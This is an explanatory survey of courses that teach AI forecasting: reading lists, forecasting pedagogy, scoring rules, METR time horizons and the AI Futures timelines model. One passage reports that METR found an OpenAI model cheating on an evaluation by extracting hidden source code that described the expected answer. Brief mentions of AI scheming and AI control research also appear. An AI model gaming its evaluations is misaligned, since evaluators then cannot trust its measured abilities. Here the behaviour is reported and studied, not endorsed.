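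The organisation had already developed its teaching method for an introductory course. Lens Academy says students read, explain ideas in their own words with help from an AI tutor, and meet weekly in groups led by volunteers. It automates scheduling and other administration because it wants each extra student to cost less than $10. At that cost, it could teach far more people than a reading group for fellows in Berkeley, although its first trial of the introductory course had only 20 students.

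A participant in a different Lens course describes the exercises in *Reflections on Lens Academy*. Students wrote down everything they could remember from a chapter before looking back at it, then noted what confused them and which claims they doubted, and then answered questions about the argument. The AI tutor commented on their reasoning, and the tests had explicit marking criteria.

Exercises like these should help a student who has skimmed Carlsmith and thinks she understood him. They can show whether she can explain why scheming might be a poor strategy, but not whether 16% is a better estimate than 40%. Lens Academy promises to improve students' forecasting, but in its announcement it doesn't mention scoring any forecasts.

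Lens Academy also takes a firmer view than Redwood does. It considers misaligned superintelligence the central risk and built its platform to teach people why. Redwood's core weeks have much the same emphasis, but its extended list also covers AI-enabled coups, biological weapons, the moral status of AIs and the governance of space.

### Courses that ask different questions

The extended list also includes Forethought's *Better Futures* essays, which AI Safety Collab, part of the European Network for AI Safety, made the basis of its Better Futures Fellowship. The free, part-time programme ran remotely from 31 August to 1 November 2026 for groups of about four to eight people who already knew the field (*Applications Open*, 2026).

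The fellows assumed that humanity gets through the arrival of advanced AI, and asked how good the future would then be. For five weeks, they spent about five hours a week discussing what a good future might look like when people disagree about morality, how AGI could concentrate power, and what characters AIs should have. In the remaining four weeks, each fellow spent five to ten hours a week on their own project, such as research on a gap they had noticed during the discussions.

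Redwood's list has no equivalent of the project phase, though its Astra fellows had research projects alongside the reading group. Projects give people practice in choosing a question and finishing something. But a fellow could do a project well without ever forecasting when AGI will arrive, so the programme suits someone who is mainly unsure what to aim for.

*AI Safety Fundamentals* (MAIA, 2026) describes an eight-week reading group run by MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), a student organisation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Only the first week is about where AI is heading. The other weeks cover subjects such as alignment, interpretability and the law. Participants do no work outside the weekly meetings.

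MAIA's *Transformative AI and Current Trajectory* covers what has driven AI progress in that opening week: more computing power, more data, more efficient algorithms, and letting models do more computation when they answer. Students also study time horizons, and should finish understanding the main arguments for both acceleration and slowdown. Redwood also spends a week on timelines and takeoff, but allows up to eight hours of reading and requires students to produce forecasts. MAIA's week is better suited to someone who doesn't yet know why people expect AI to improve at all.

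### What the lists leave out

Week 1 of Redwood Research's syllabus includes two optional items featuring sceptics about the pace of AI progress. In one, Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who doubts that AI will transform the economy quickly, discusses with the forecaster Ajeya Cotra whether AI progress has a speed limit. The other is an Epoch AI article arguing that AGI is decades away. The starred readings for that week are *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* and the AI Futures Project's model, so someone who reads only those won't see a full argument for slow progress.

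Critics of particular safety arguments are easier to find. Carlsmith gives arguments both for and against expecting AIs to scheme, and in week 3 Redwood puts *The Case Against AI Control Research* next to the first starred reading. So students get more material for doubting that an AI would scheme than for doubting that AI will soon be powerful enough for scheming to matter. This is a weakness for anyone using the list as a general course in AI forecasting.

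The MIT course also leaves some of its sceptical material until late. But its further readings for the opening week include a 2025 trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers, and a 2008 debate in which the economist Robin Hanson disputes that a single AI could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world.

Hanson's side of that debate draws on earlier changes in the rate of economic growth, which is about the closest either reading list comes to economic history. Redwood has no title on the subject in its core weeks or its extended list. The nearest is probably *The Industrial Explosion*, an optional reading about future growth. The omission matters for takeoff because a student who has never read about how long factories took to reorganise around electric motors has little basis for guessing how long companies will take to reorganise around AI. One commenter on Redwood Research's list,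 however, wanted less attention to economic parameters and more to how soon AI that surpasses top researchers could build nanobots.

Of the omissions, scored practice would be the easiest to fix. Redwood's students share a median forecast for takeoff and estimate the probability of scheming, but neither forecast can be scored by the end of the course. The compiler usefully suggests considering how the predictions in the readings have fared, but this doesn't test the students' own forecasts. The MATS staff who compiled an earlier syllabus on AI safety strategy expected most improvement to come from repeated practice, ideally with good feedback from a mentor or peers.

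A reading group could add forecasting practice with little extra work. At the first meeting, students could each write down probabilities for 20 questions that will be settled by the last meeting, such as whether a named company will release a new model or whether METR will publish a new time horizon. Twenty answers are too few to measure anyone's calibration closely, and success on such questions may not carry over to forecasting AGI. But a student who gave 90% to ten events and saw only five happen would have good reason to be less confident.

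## How is forecasting judgement taught?

Some university courses give students scored practice in forecasting, which AI futurism syllabuses leave out. Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, first taught his forecasting course in 2022, when its instructors believed no other university had offered one like it. UC Berkeley's 2024–25 catalogue lists it as a regular three-unit course. Students compare their reasoning on Fridays, and the instructors compete against them on a public leaderboard.

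The questions can be ordinary. For one homework assignment, described in *Inner Game of Forecasting* (2025), students had to forecast how full the campus weight room would be at 8:30 on a Wednesday morning. The answer was 76%, and they could look back at their reasoning in class the following week.

### From reading to a probability

*Course Overview* divides a forecast into three steps. First, the student forms a worldview. To forecast Covid cases, for example, she reads about how epidemics grow and end and how people change their behaviour when cases rise. She then lists relevant considerations, such as the current growth rate. Finally, she combines these into a probability for each possible outcome, which takes some statistics and a lot of intuition. The instructors think a few hours of practice can fix most problems with the probabilities. After that, forecasts go badly wrong mainly because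 the forecaster has missed something important.

In *Turning Considerations into Probabilities*, Steinhardt (2024) works through the last step in detail. He forecast when the seven-day average of Covid hospitalisations in the United Kingdom would peak, using only what people knew by 21 December 2021. He assumed that the wave would infect about 6.7 million people and that new cases would peak when half of them had been infected. Reaching that point from the 200,000 cases so far would take about four doublings, or 10 days if cases doubled every 2.4 days. He added nine days because hospitalisations follow cases and three because a seven-day average lags, which gave 12 January.

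He then considered two ways his forecast could be wrong. First, the calculation might describe the wave poorly. He gave a 15% chance that herd immunity would end the wave instead of pressure on hospitals, which would move the peak about five days later. He gave 15% to much faster doubling (four days earlier) and 10% to a long plateau as people adjusted their behaviour (12 days later). Second, the calculation might be sound but its inputs slightly off. A one-day error in the doubling time moves the peak by 4.1 days, while a one-day error in the hospital lag moves it by only one. Input errors alone gave him a 70% interval of 8 to 17 January. Allowing for both kinds of error, he put the median at 13 January, with a 25% chance of 7 January or earlier and a 25% chance of 18 January or later.

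Afterwards, Steinhardt checked the parts of the forecast separately. He had thought there might be 70,000 patients in hospital, but there were about 20,000. His estimate of total cases was close, but he concluded that this was for the wrong reason. He wouldn't have learned either fact by checking only the date.

Misha Yagudin, an experienced forecaster who commented on the lecture, thought the write-up left out the most important part: becoming less confused about the subject. He doesn't start looking for considerations until he has some idea of how the process works. This is probably the best argument for combining a forecasting course with something like Redwood's reading list.

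### Reference classes and trends

The base rate of an event is how often it has happened in a reference class. Beck notes in *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?* that forecasters often use the two terms interchangeably. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2021) uses as its main example the chance, as of November 2021, that Joe Biden would still be president three years later. Presidents had completed 49 of 58 terms, or 84%. Biden had already served 288 days, and 92% of presidents who got that far had completed their terms. But he was 78, and actuarial tables gave a man of his age about a 15% chance of dying before the end of the term.

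The chapter then splits the question by cause: 2% for resignation, removal or the end of the presidency itself, 3.5% for assassination, and 10.5% for natural death, adjusted for Biden's wealth. These add up to 16%, so the chance of finishing the term is again 84%. The split lets the forecaster account for age, but it requires several arbitrary choices, and her own biases can affect each one.

Choosing past cases that match the question more closely usually leaves fewer of them. In *Combining Forecasts* (Steinhardt, 2022), an earlier post about the same methods, the task was to forecast whether *Will*, the number one nonfiction book on Amazon, would be in the top three the next week. A third of 15 top-three books had stayed there, compared with one of only five number ones. The choice of period can matter as much. Steinhardt also calculated that American presidents had died in office at a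 rate of 3.4% a year since 1789, but none had since 1970.

A forecaster who is free to choose among reference classes can pick one that gives the answer she already believes. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* describes an article that gave Donald Trump a 3% chance of winning in 2016, partly because it put him in a class of candidates who attract media attention but "could never be president". The chapter recommends using the simplest class available or averaging over many classes.

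If a quantity is changing quickly, past averages won't help much. *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting* distinguishes between assuming things will stay as they are and assuming they'll keep changing at the same rate. The first works well for homework. If the last three assignments took 12 to 16 hours, the next one probably won't take the seven a student has planned. The second would have worked better for Covid in February 2020, at least for a few weeks. Cases were soon doubling about every 4.5 days, and at that rate everyone in the world would have caught it within four months.

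The chapter gives no firm rule for when a trend will end. The lecturer thought most people underestimate how long trends last, and in early 2022 guessed that the computing used for the largest AI experiments would keep growing tenfold a year for four more years. A footnote added later, based on two record-setting models, put recent growth at only about twofold a year.

### Why honest probabilities score best

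To calculate a Brier score, code each event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, subtract that from the forecast, square the difference, and average the squares. Lower is better. Suppose a student makes three forecasts:

| Forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Happened (1) | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | Did not happen (0) | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | Did not happen (0) | 0.04 |

Her score is (0.01 + 0.49 + 0.04)/3 = 0.18. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so she did better than that, even though one bad miss accounts for about nine-tenths of her total error.

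Averaging the errors without squaring them would reward forecasters for exaggerating. Joseph Ornstein, who teaches a course called How To Predict The Future at the University of Georgia, shows this in his slides, *Brier Scores*, with a television meteorologist who believes there is an 80% chance of rain. If she reports 80%, her expected error is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, but if she reports 100%, it is only 0.2. With squared errors, her expected score is 0.16 if she reports 80% and 0.2 if she reports 100%, so she does better by reporting what she believes.

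If a forecaster thinks an event has probability *p* and reports *r*, her expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)². The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event, which she can't change. The second term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when *r* equals *p*. So whatever her belief, she gets the best expected score only by reporting it. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

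Besides the Brier score, Zhang and Ding teach the logarithmic score in *Scoring Rules*. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The two scores differ most when something judged unlikely happens. If an event happens that one forecaster put at 1% and another at 0.1%, their Brier scores are nearly the same (0.98 and just under 1), but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9. The logarithmic score is therefore better at separating forecasters on questions about rare catastrophes. It is less intuitive, though, and *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) argues for sometimes giving up strict properness in training if trainees find another rule easier to understand.

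### Grading students on accuracy

Ornstein makes accuracy part of the grade. In the autumn 2024 syllabus, *How To Predict The Future*, Ornstein (2024) required a Brier score below 0.2 on at least 35 of 40 questions for an A. The questions were about social and political events, and students suggested most of them. In the autumn 2025 edition, Ornstein (2025) cut the questions to 27, added two exams, and required a score below 0.22 for an A-level grade and below 0.25 for a B-level one. A student who answers 50% every time will score exactly 0.25 and just miss the B standard, but can still get a B− by meeting the other B-level requirements.

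The 2025 students also forecast under different conditions. In 2024, students submitted each forecast before class. In 2025, they submitted it at the end of class, after three to five students had presented written briefings on the question and the class had discussed it. Students may also consult friends, experts and language models, as long as they write their own work. Consulting others is good forecasting practice, but it means a score reflects the quality of the discussion as well as the student's own judgement.

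Scores from different years aren't directly comparable either, because some questions are harder than others. An Alignment Forum page also called *Scoring Rules* points out that average Brier scores encourage people to forecast only on questions they know well. Ornstein limits this by requiring 24 of the 27 forecasts for a top grade.

A fixed threshold can also undo the incentive for honesty. The Brier score rewards honest forecasts from students who want the best expected score, but some may only want to pass. Suppose a student needs an average below 0.22, her first 26 forecasts average 0.225, and she believes the last event is 60% likely. If she forecasts 60%, she will miss the standard whatever happens. If she forecasts 75%, she will meet it if the event happens, so by her own estimate exaggerating gives her a 60% chance of passing. A leaderboard creates a similar temptation, since a student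 in tenth place who wants to finish first needs to take risks.

### How to run and read a calibration exercise

In the first weeks of the Berkeley course, students practise estimating quantities that are already known. *Calibration Group Exercises* (2022) is a worksheet for groups of two or three, who have an hour and may not use the internet. The students write down their reasoning and an 80% interval for each quantity, such as the weight of the stone blocks in the Great Pyramid, the number of students at Berkeley, or the percentage of federal criminal defendants who go to trial.

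Hernandez and Ding explain in *Why Care About Forecasting?* that students should want about 80% of their intervals to contain the right answer. Over 20 questions, that means about 16. A well-calibrated student would get 11 or fewer only about 1% of the time, so a student who gets 11 is almost certainly making her intervals too narrow. A score of 13 is weaker evidence, since a well-calibrated student would get 13 or fewer about 9% of the time. A well-calibrated student would also get all 20 only about 1% of the time, so a perfect score suggests that her intervals are too wide to be useful.

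A forecaster can be well calibrated and still tell people little. Ornstein's slides give the example of a doctor who tells every pregnant patient that there is a 50% chance of a boy. The doctor is perfectly calibrated, but an ultrasound technician who can tell each patient the sex with certainty is just as well calibrated and much more useful. Georgia Tech's *Structured Analytic Techniques and Cognitive Modeling* (2026), a psychology seminar, uses both Brier scores and calibration summaries, which is sensible because a Brier score alone doesn't show whether a student is overconfident or knows little about the subject.

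The Berkeley instructors also want students to notice what confidence feels like. In a 2025 exercise, students had about 20 seconds to place each of several statements on a "likelihood thermometer". One was "57 is a prime number", which feels true to many people but is false (57 = 3 × 19). Students then compared their placements with the rest of the group.

In *The Inner Game of Forecasting*, Zhang urges students to examine their reasoning as well as their results, because results can mislead. He imagines a forecaster who is sure that a candidate will win because of Michigan, Virginia and Georgia. The candidate loses all three but wins by taking California, so the forecaster scores well despite a bad argument. Zhang was also wary of the course's own leaderboard, and predicted that at least four of the top five students would be out of the top ten by the end.

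Trials have found that short training improves forecasts of geopolitical events, but they didn't test Jacob Steinhardt's forecasting course. One reader of the course's lecture notes thought its approach was quite different from those in the published experiments and asked what evidence supported it.

### Working an AI question

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a student wants to estimate the probability that AI able to do all white-collar work will exist by the end of 2036. Such AI has never existed, so a simple base rate would be zero. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* suggests Laplace's rule of succession for such cases. If an event has had *n* chances to occur and never has, its probability next time is 1/(*n* + 2). For example, someone who was late to your first two meetings has a 25% chance of being on time for the third. The probability that the event happens at least once in the next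 *m* chances is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

If she counts from 1956, when AI research began as a field, there have been 70 years without success, and the rule gives a probability of 10/81, or 12%, for success in the next ten years. If she counts from 2012, when deep learning began to take over the field, there have been only 14 years without success, and the probability is 10/25, or 40%.

The rule also has the strange implication that every event has a 50% chance of happening on the first try, so AI researchers would have had even odds of success in their first year. The chapter describes the same problem with the first American president resigning, and suggests starting from a lower guess. It recommends a report by Tom Davidson that applies this approach to AI. If the student thinks the chance in the first year was 1%, her 12% falls to about 6%.

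She could find many other classes. *Multitudinous outside views*, written by a superforecaster, predicts that a dozen AI researchers would supply at least another dozen, and recommends considering several. This student settles on 10%. She leaves out the 40% because she would choose 2012 as a starting point only if she already knew that deep learning had worked, and she is about to count that evidence separately.

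Next, she weighs rapid gains on software tasks and METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled against AI models' poor performance on open-ended work such as designing new evaluations. Suppose she judges this evidence five times as likely if such AI will exist by 2036 as if it won't. Her odds go from 1:9 to 5:9, which is 36%. Then she asks, as Steinhardt did about Covid, what could invalidate the calculation. She gives a one in six chance that a war, a chip shortage or a government ban will stop such AI from arriving by 2036 when it otherwise would have, which lowers her forecast to 30%.

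All the judgements here are invented, and the factor of five matters most. A factor of two would have given her 15%, and a factor of ten 44%. She can get better at noticing that she needs such a factor, but she cannot work out its value from the base rate.

### Combining forecasts

Combining several people's forecasts usually gives a better forecast than relying on one person's. Steinhardt and Jagadeesan, in *Combining Forecasts (Part 1)*, tested this on the class of spring 2022. Over five questions, the mean of the students' forecasts beat 91.5% of the students. The trimmed mean, which leaves out the most extreme answers, beat 86.4%, and the median beat 68.4%. On a single question, the mean beat only 67.8%, probably because many students can be lucky once but few are lucky five times. Five questions are too few to establish that the mean is the best of the three methods, and a single extreme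 answer can make the mean badly wrong.

*Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 50 years of research on combining forecasts and describes combining as a widely used way to improve accuracy. *Combining Forecasts* (Armstrong, 2001) recommends starting with equal weights, using five or more methods where feasible, and taking a trimmed mean when there are at least five.

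Part of the benefit of averaging forecasts is mathematical. Suppose one student gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it 50%, so the mean forecast is 30%. If the event happens, the students' Brier scores are 0.81 and 0.25, an average of 0.53, while the mean forecast scores 0.49. If it doesn't, the students average 0.13 and the mean forecast scores 0.09. Because the Brier score squares errors, the mean forecast can't do worse than the average of the individual scores, though it can easily do worse than the better forecaster.

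Some forecasters use the geometric mean of the odds instead. The odds are 1:9 for 10% and 1:1 for 50%. Multiplying 1/9 by 1 and taking the square root gives odds of 1:3, or 25%. The choice between 25% and 30% hardly matters here, because if the right answer is 25%, saying 30% adds only 0.0025 to the expected Brier score.

The choice of method for combining forecasts matters a great deal when one forecast is close to zero or one. For forecasts of 0.1% and 50%, the mean is 25% and the geometric mean of odds gives about 3%. Someone deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe would spend very different amounts depending on which number they used. The mean makes sense if the two forecasters have rival models and either could be right, because an even chance that the true probability is 50% is enough to keep the total at 25% or more. The geometric mean of odds has the advantage of giving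 the same result whether the forecasters update on new evidence before or after combining their forecasts. But it also gives extremely confident forecasters great influence, and a single forecast of 0% brings the result to zero.

Another option is to weight each person's forecast. Steinhardt and Jagadeesan, in *Combining Forecasts (Part 2)*, show that if forecasters make independent and unbiased errors, each weight should be proportional to 1/σ², where σ is the typical size of that person's error. They consider 1/σ² too aggressive in practice, because people tend to make the same mistakes, so they lean towards 1/σ.

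*Combining Forecasts* (Steinhardt, 2025) illustrates the difference with ten guesses at the atomic number of cadmium, which is 48. Each guesser also stated the width of an 80% interval. The plain mean was 62.5, weights of 1/σ gave 59.6, and weights of 1/σ² gave 55.2. The 1/σ² weights came closest, but mostly because one person, who guessed 40 with an interval only ten wide, received about 40% of the weight. If that interval was centred on the guess, it ran from 35 to 45 and missed the answer. The person was overconfident, but the low guess happened to pull the average towards 48.

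Groups can also discuss their forecasts before averaging them. In the Delphi method, forecasters write down their predictions and reasons separately, share them, revise their predictions, and take the mean of the final answers. Starting separately keeps the group from settling on the first number anyone mentions.

### Which skills carry over to AGI

Students can practise many of these skills without knowing when AGI will arrive. They can try several reference classes for AGI, look for ways their whole calculation could be wrong, and combine their forecasts with other people's. Calibration exercises probably help too, since a student who has found her intervals too narrow on 20 unfamiliar subjects has reason to widen them on another. But good calibration on questions such as student numbers at Berkeley may not carry over to AI.

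Knowing how much weight to give each consideration is harder to transfer. Zhang thinks students learn this much as tennis players learn a forehand, by repeating it until they have a feel for it. A student who forecasts many football matches may find that the injury list is often a better guide than the last four results. The student with the AGI question cannot find out whether five was too high. Weighting forecasters by track record has the same problem, because nobody has a track record on the arrival of AGI.

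Ornstein limits forecasting to events one to three months away. The first-year seminar version, the University of Georgia's *How To Predict The Future* (2023), gave one week to "The Long Future" and assigned no readings for it.

Even a resolved AGI question would be weak evidence of who had forecast well. Suppose the student's 30% is exactly right and a classmate says 10%. There's a 70% chance that the event won't happen, in which case the classmate gets the better Brier score, 0.01 against 0.09. Over many such questions the student would score better, but it would take more than 80 independent ones before her expected lead was twice its typical random error.

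## How are students taught to model AI timelines and takeoff?

Forecasters who start from base rates have to guess how much to adjust for recent AI progress. A timelines model splits that guess into smaller ones, such as how fast AI is improving and how capable it must become, and lets them see how changing each one affects the predicted date. In the first week of Redwood's reading list, students compare two measures of progress, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and decide which they would rather extrapolate. They also enter their own estimates in the AI Futures Project's model and share the resulting takeoff forecast.

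### METR's time horizon

METR fits a curve to each AI model's results. As METR (2026) explains in a review of its own calculations, the chance that a model succeeds at a task of length *t* is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The same two numbers give the 80% time horizon, which is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, so its β was about 0.6. On a curve that shallow, the model should still succeed at 40% of 24-hour tasks. A student who thinks of the horizon as the point where a model stops being able to do things has misunderstood it.

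Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and those failures flatten the whole curve. When METR rescored Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

A few tasks can also greatly change a model's estimated horizon. METR's suite had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. When METR left out the 15% or so that are public, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped by 40%, to just over seven hours, mainly because the model had done very well on a few public tasks in AI research. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them. The original suite had fewer tasks, and *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 that take between one and four hours, the range in which the best models of 2025 were improving.

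The human times are rough too. METR's analysis suggests that about 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. Allowing for this noise might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR is very unsure of the size of the correction and thinks the choice of tasks matters more.

Redwood also assigns METR (2026), in which one of the measure's designers explains its limits and warns that horizons differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of work. METR extended the method beyond software in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) and found that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. The software tasks are also self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve other people. So if METR reports a three-year horizon, it will be unclear whether that means three years of work with or without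 a manager's feedback.

METR also has to decide what counts as success. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

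### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index, the ECI, combines scores from many benchmarks (41 by June 2026). To work out which of two benchmarks is harder, Epoch compares the results of models tested on both. A model earns a higher ECI by doing well on harder benchmarks. Two models can therefore be placed on the same scale even if they have never been given the same test, much as chess ratings cover players who have never met. This matters because, according to Epoch AI, a typical benchmark saturates within one to three years.

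An ECI value has no natural unit, so Epoch AI also publishes curves that convert it into an expected score on each benchmark. For example, GPT-5 mini (medium setting) has an ECI of 142. It scored 78% on a mock version of an American school mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems. GPT-5 nano (high setting) has an ECI three points lower and scored 8% on FrontierMath. The same three-point gap would make little difference to scores on a benchmark that both models had nearly solved.

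Because the index is a single number, it can't show that a model is strong at mathematics and weak at reading diagrams, although Epoch also publishes separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. It also can't cover kinds of work that have no benchmark. No one knows what ECI score an AI would need for a company to replace its researchers with it. In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project put the leading score at 161, rising by 15 points a year. A student who extends that line to 2030 gets a score of about 210, but still has to decide what that score would mean.

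ECI is probably the better choice for judging whether progress has sped up, because sparse coverage in one set of tasks distorts it less. Time horizon is better when a student needs an endpoint, since she can at least begin to relate hours of human work to a job. Both usually cover only released models. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could have seen a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Anthropic's unreleased models made that interpretation much harder to defend.

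### From 16 hours to a working month

Suppose a student wants to estimate when AI will reach a 50% time horizon of 167 hours, about a working month. She starts from 16 hours, METR's lower bound for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, which was at the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. The horizon has to grow by a factor of 167/16, or 10.4, which takes about 3.4 doublings.

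Next she needs a doubling time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, but in March it corrected a mistake that had inflated recent horizons by up to about a fifth. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo estimated four months and Lifland four and a half.

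| Doubling time | Wait | Date, counting from April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | February 2027 |
| 4 months | 13.5 months | May 2027 |
| 7 months | 24 months | Spring 2028 |

METR's own extrapolation, in the original paper, had put a one-month horizon in 2030.

If the true horizon in April was eight hours or 32, the forecast date moves by one doubling time, which is three to seven months. Requiring higher reliability moves it further. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about a tenth of its 50% horizon. If that gap holds for later models, a student forecasting 80% success on month-long tasks must add another 3.4 doublings, which roughly doubles the wait.

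The choice of doubling time is harder, because the recent pace may not last. *METR Time Horizons* expects it to slow in 2026 or 2027. Developers have been rapidly increasing the computing they use for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and they can't keep increasing it at that rate once it takes up a sizable share of their total. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a forecast that was too low. In January 2026 she started from a horizon of about five hours and gave 24 hours as her median for the end of the year, which already allowed for some acceleration. Within weeks METR had measured about 12 hours, and she called her software forecasts "much too conservative".

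What a trend line measures also matters. Naam compares internal data from OpenAI with extrapolations of METR's chart and finds that the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could do at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. If he's right, a student could extend METR's trend correctly and still be badly wrong about the work AI does inside a company.

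### The AI Futures Model

The simple extrapolation also assumes that whatever drives AI progress will carry on as before. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaces the calendar with *effective compute*, which combines the computing power used for training with improvements in software. If better algorithms let a company get the same result from half the computing, its effective compute has doubled. The model tracks five main milestones:

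| Milestone | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | AI can replace a leading company's entire programming staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | AI can replace the company's researchers as well |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | AI's lead over the company's best researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median one |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
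| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | AI's lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

In the first stage, AI gradually takes over coding. The modellers forecast the leading company's computing power and staff numbers, and the model calculates how much AI assistance speeds up the company's research. The second stage, from AC to SAR, depends largely on *research taste*, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In the third stage, AI does all the research and improves itself, until it approaches the limits of intelligence or runs short of computing power for experiments.

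Each set of parameter values produces one possible future. The program simulates many futures, drawing the values from ranges that a forecaster has chosen, and the resulting dates form a probability distribution. On the web app, a student can replace the team's estimates with her own, such as how fast the time horizon is doubling or what horizon an Automated Coder would need, and watch the distribution change. The team acknowledges that data supports only some of the values and the rest are intuitive guesses.

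The horizon requirement is one of the hardest parameters to guess. Kokotajlo wonders whether an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of only one month or one of 100 years. Those are about ten doublings apart, which is nearly three and a half years if each doubling takes four months. In April 2026 he cut his own requirement from three years to one, partly because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

For this reason, in August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to locate the Automated Coder. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The team prefers the other, *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so the team assumes that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, an excess that doubles every five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The excess therefore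 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. A student can check by hand how much each guess matters:

| Estimates | Wait | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.2, not 2 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| Uplift needed is 32, not 20 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| Excess doubles every 3.5 months, not 5 | 15 months | November 2027 |

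The required uplift, the counterpart of the troublesome horizon requirement, now changes the forecast by only a few months. The present uplift changes it by a year, but the evidence for it is poor. Kokotajlo drew partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, who on average reported an uplift of 4 in April. By October some were claiming 12 in informal polls, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and METR regarded those answers as very weak evidence. A METR trial found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thinks this is too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

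One reader of the August update raised the more basic objection that however much AI speeds up human programmers, this doesn't show that it could do anything without them. The full model deals with this by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task, which is reasonable but can't be inferred from the uplift figures.

The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. This agreement should count for less because the same few people chose the parameters for all three methods. They concede that they may have been unconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, and Lifland had looked at the simplified uplift model's results before setting his uplift parameters.

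None of the forecasters simply adopts the model's output. In December 2025 Lifland's parameters gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, but he moved it to mid-2032, mostly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. The size of his adjustment suggests that students should also consider what the model may have missed, rather than share only the number from the web app.

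### A curve that reaches infinity

Lifland had good reason to expect undiscovered mistakes. In June 2025 the blogger titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the best-known criticism of the scenario's forecasts. A main target was the "superexponential" version of the time-horizon forecast, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. titotal argued that this curve had little evidence behind it and largely determined the forecast's result in advance.

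Suppose an AI's time horizon first doubles in four months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon then becomes infinite after 40 months, wherever it starts. An AI with a one-hour horizon would reach a working month in 22 months, and one with a one-second horizon would take 35. With ordinary exponential growth and a four-month doubling time, the one-hour AI would take two and a half years and the one-second AI more than six. The starting point makes little difference in the first model because its forecast depends mainly on the assumed shape of the curve.

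The AI Futures Project still prefers a superexponential curve. It argues that if AI will one day outperform people at tasks of every length, its time horizon will then be infinite, and an exponential trend never reaches infinity. In its account of the measure's limits, METR calls this a good argument but notes that there is little data on how sharply the trend will bend. The argument seems right, but it implies only that the curve must turn upwards at some point, and a student can't tell from it whether that will be next year or in 2040. When METR compared curves for models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than one that reaches infinity.

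The forecast date depends heavily on this parameter. In December 2025, Kokotajlo found that switching to a pure exponential moved his forecast for the Automated Coder back five years, to 2034, although a four-month doubling time brought it forward again to 2030. METR researcher Thomas Kwa reports in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that changing this parameter alone can move the date from 2028 to 2049. Students who use the time-horizon version of the web app should change it first.

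The AI Futures Project has since accepted other errors in its AI 2027 model. The model did not properly account for diminishing returns in software research, an assumption the team hadn't noticed it was making. A bug also exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. With Lifland's median parameters, the old model put its main milestone, a somewhat more demanding version of the Automated Coder, in January 2027, while the new model put it in December 2031. About two of those five years came from a smaller estimated effect of early automation, and about one each from updated parameters, slower growth in computing and staff, and including the computing power that experiments need.

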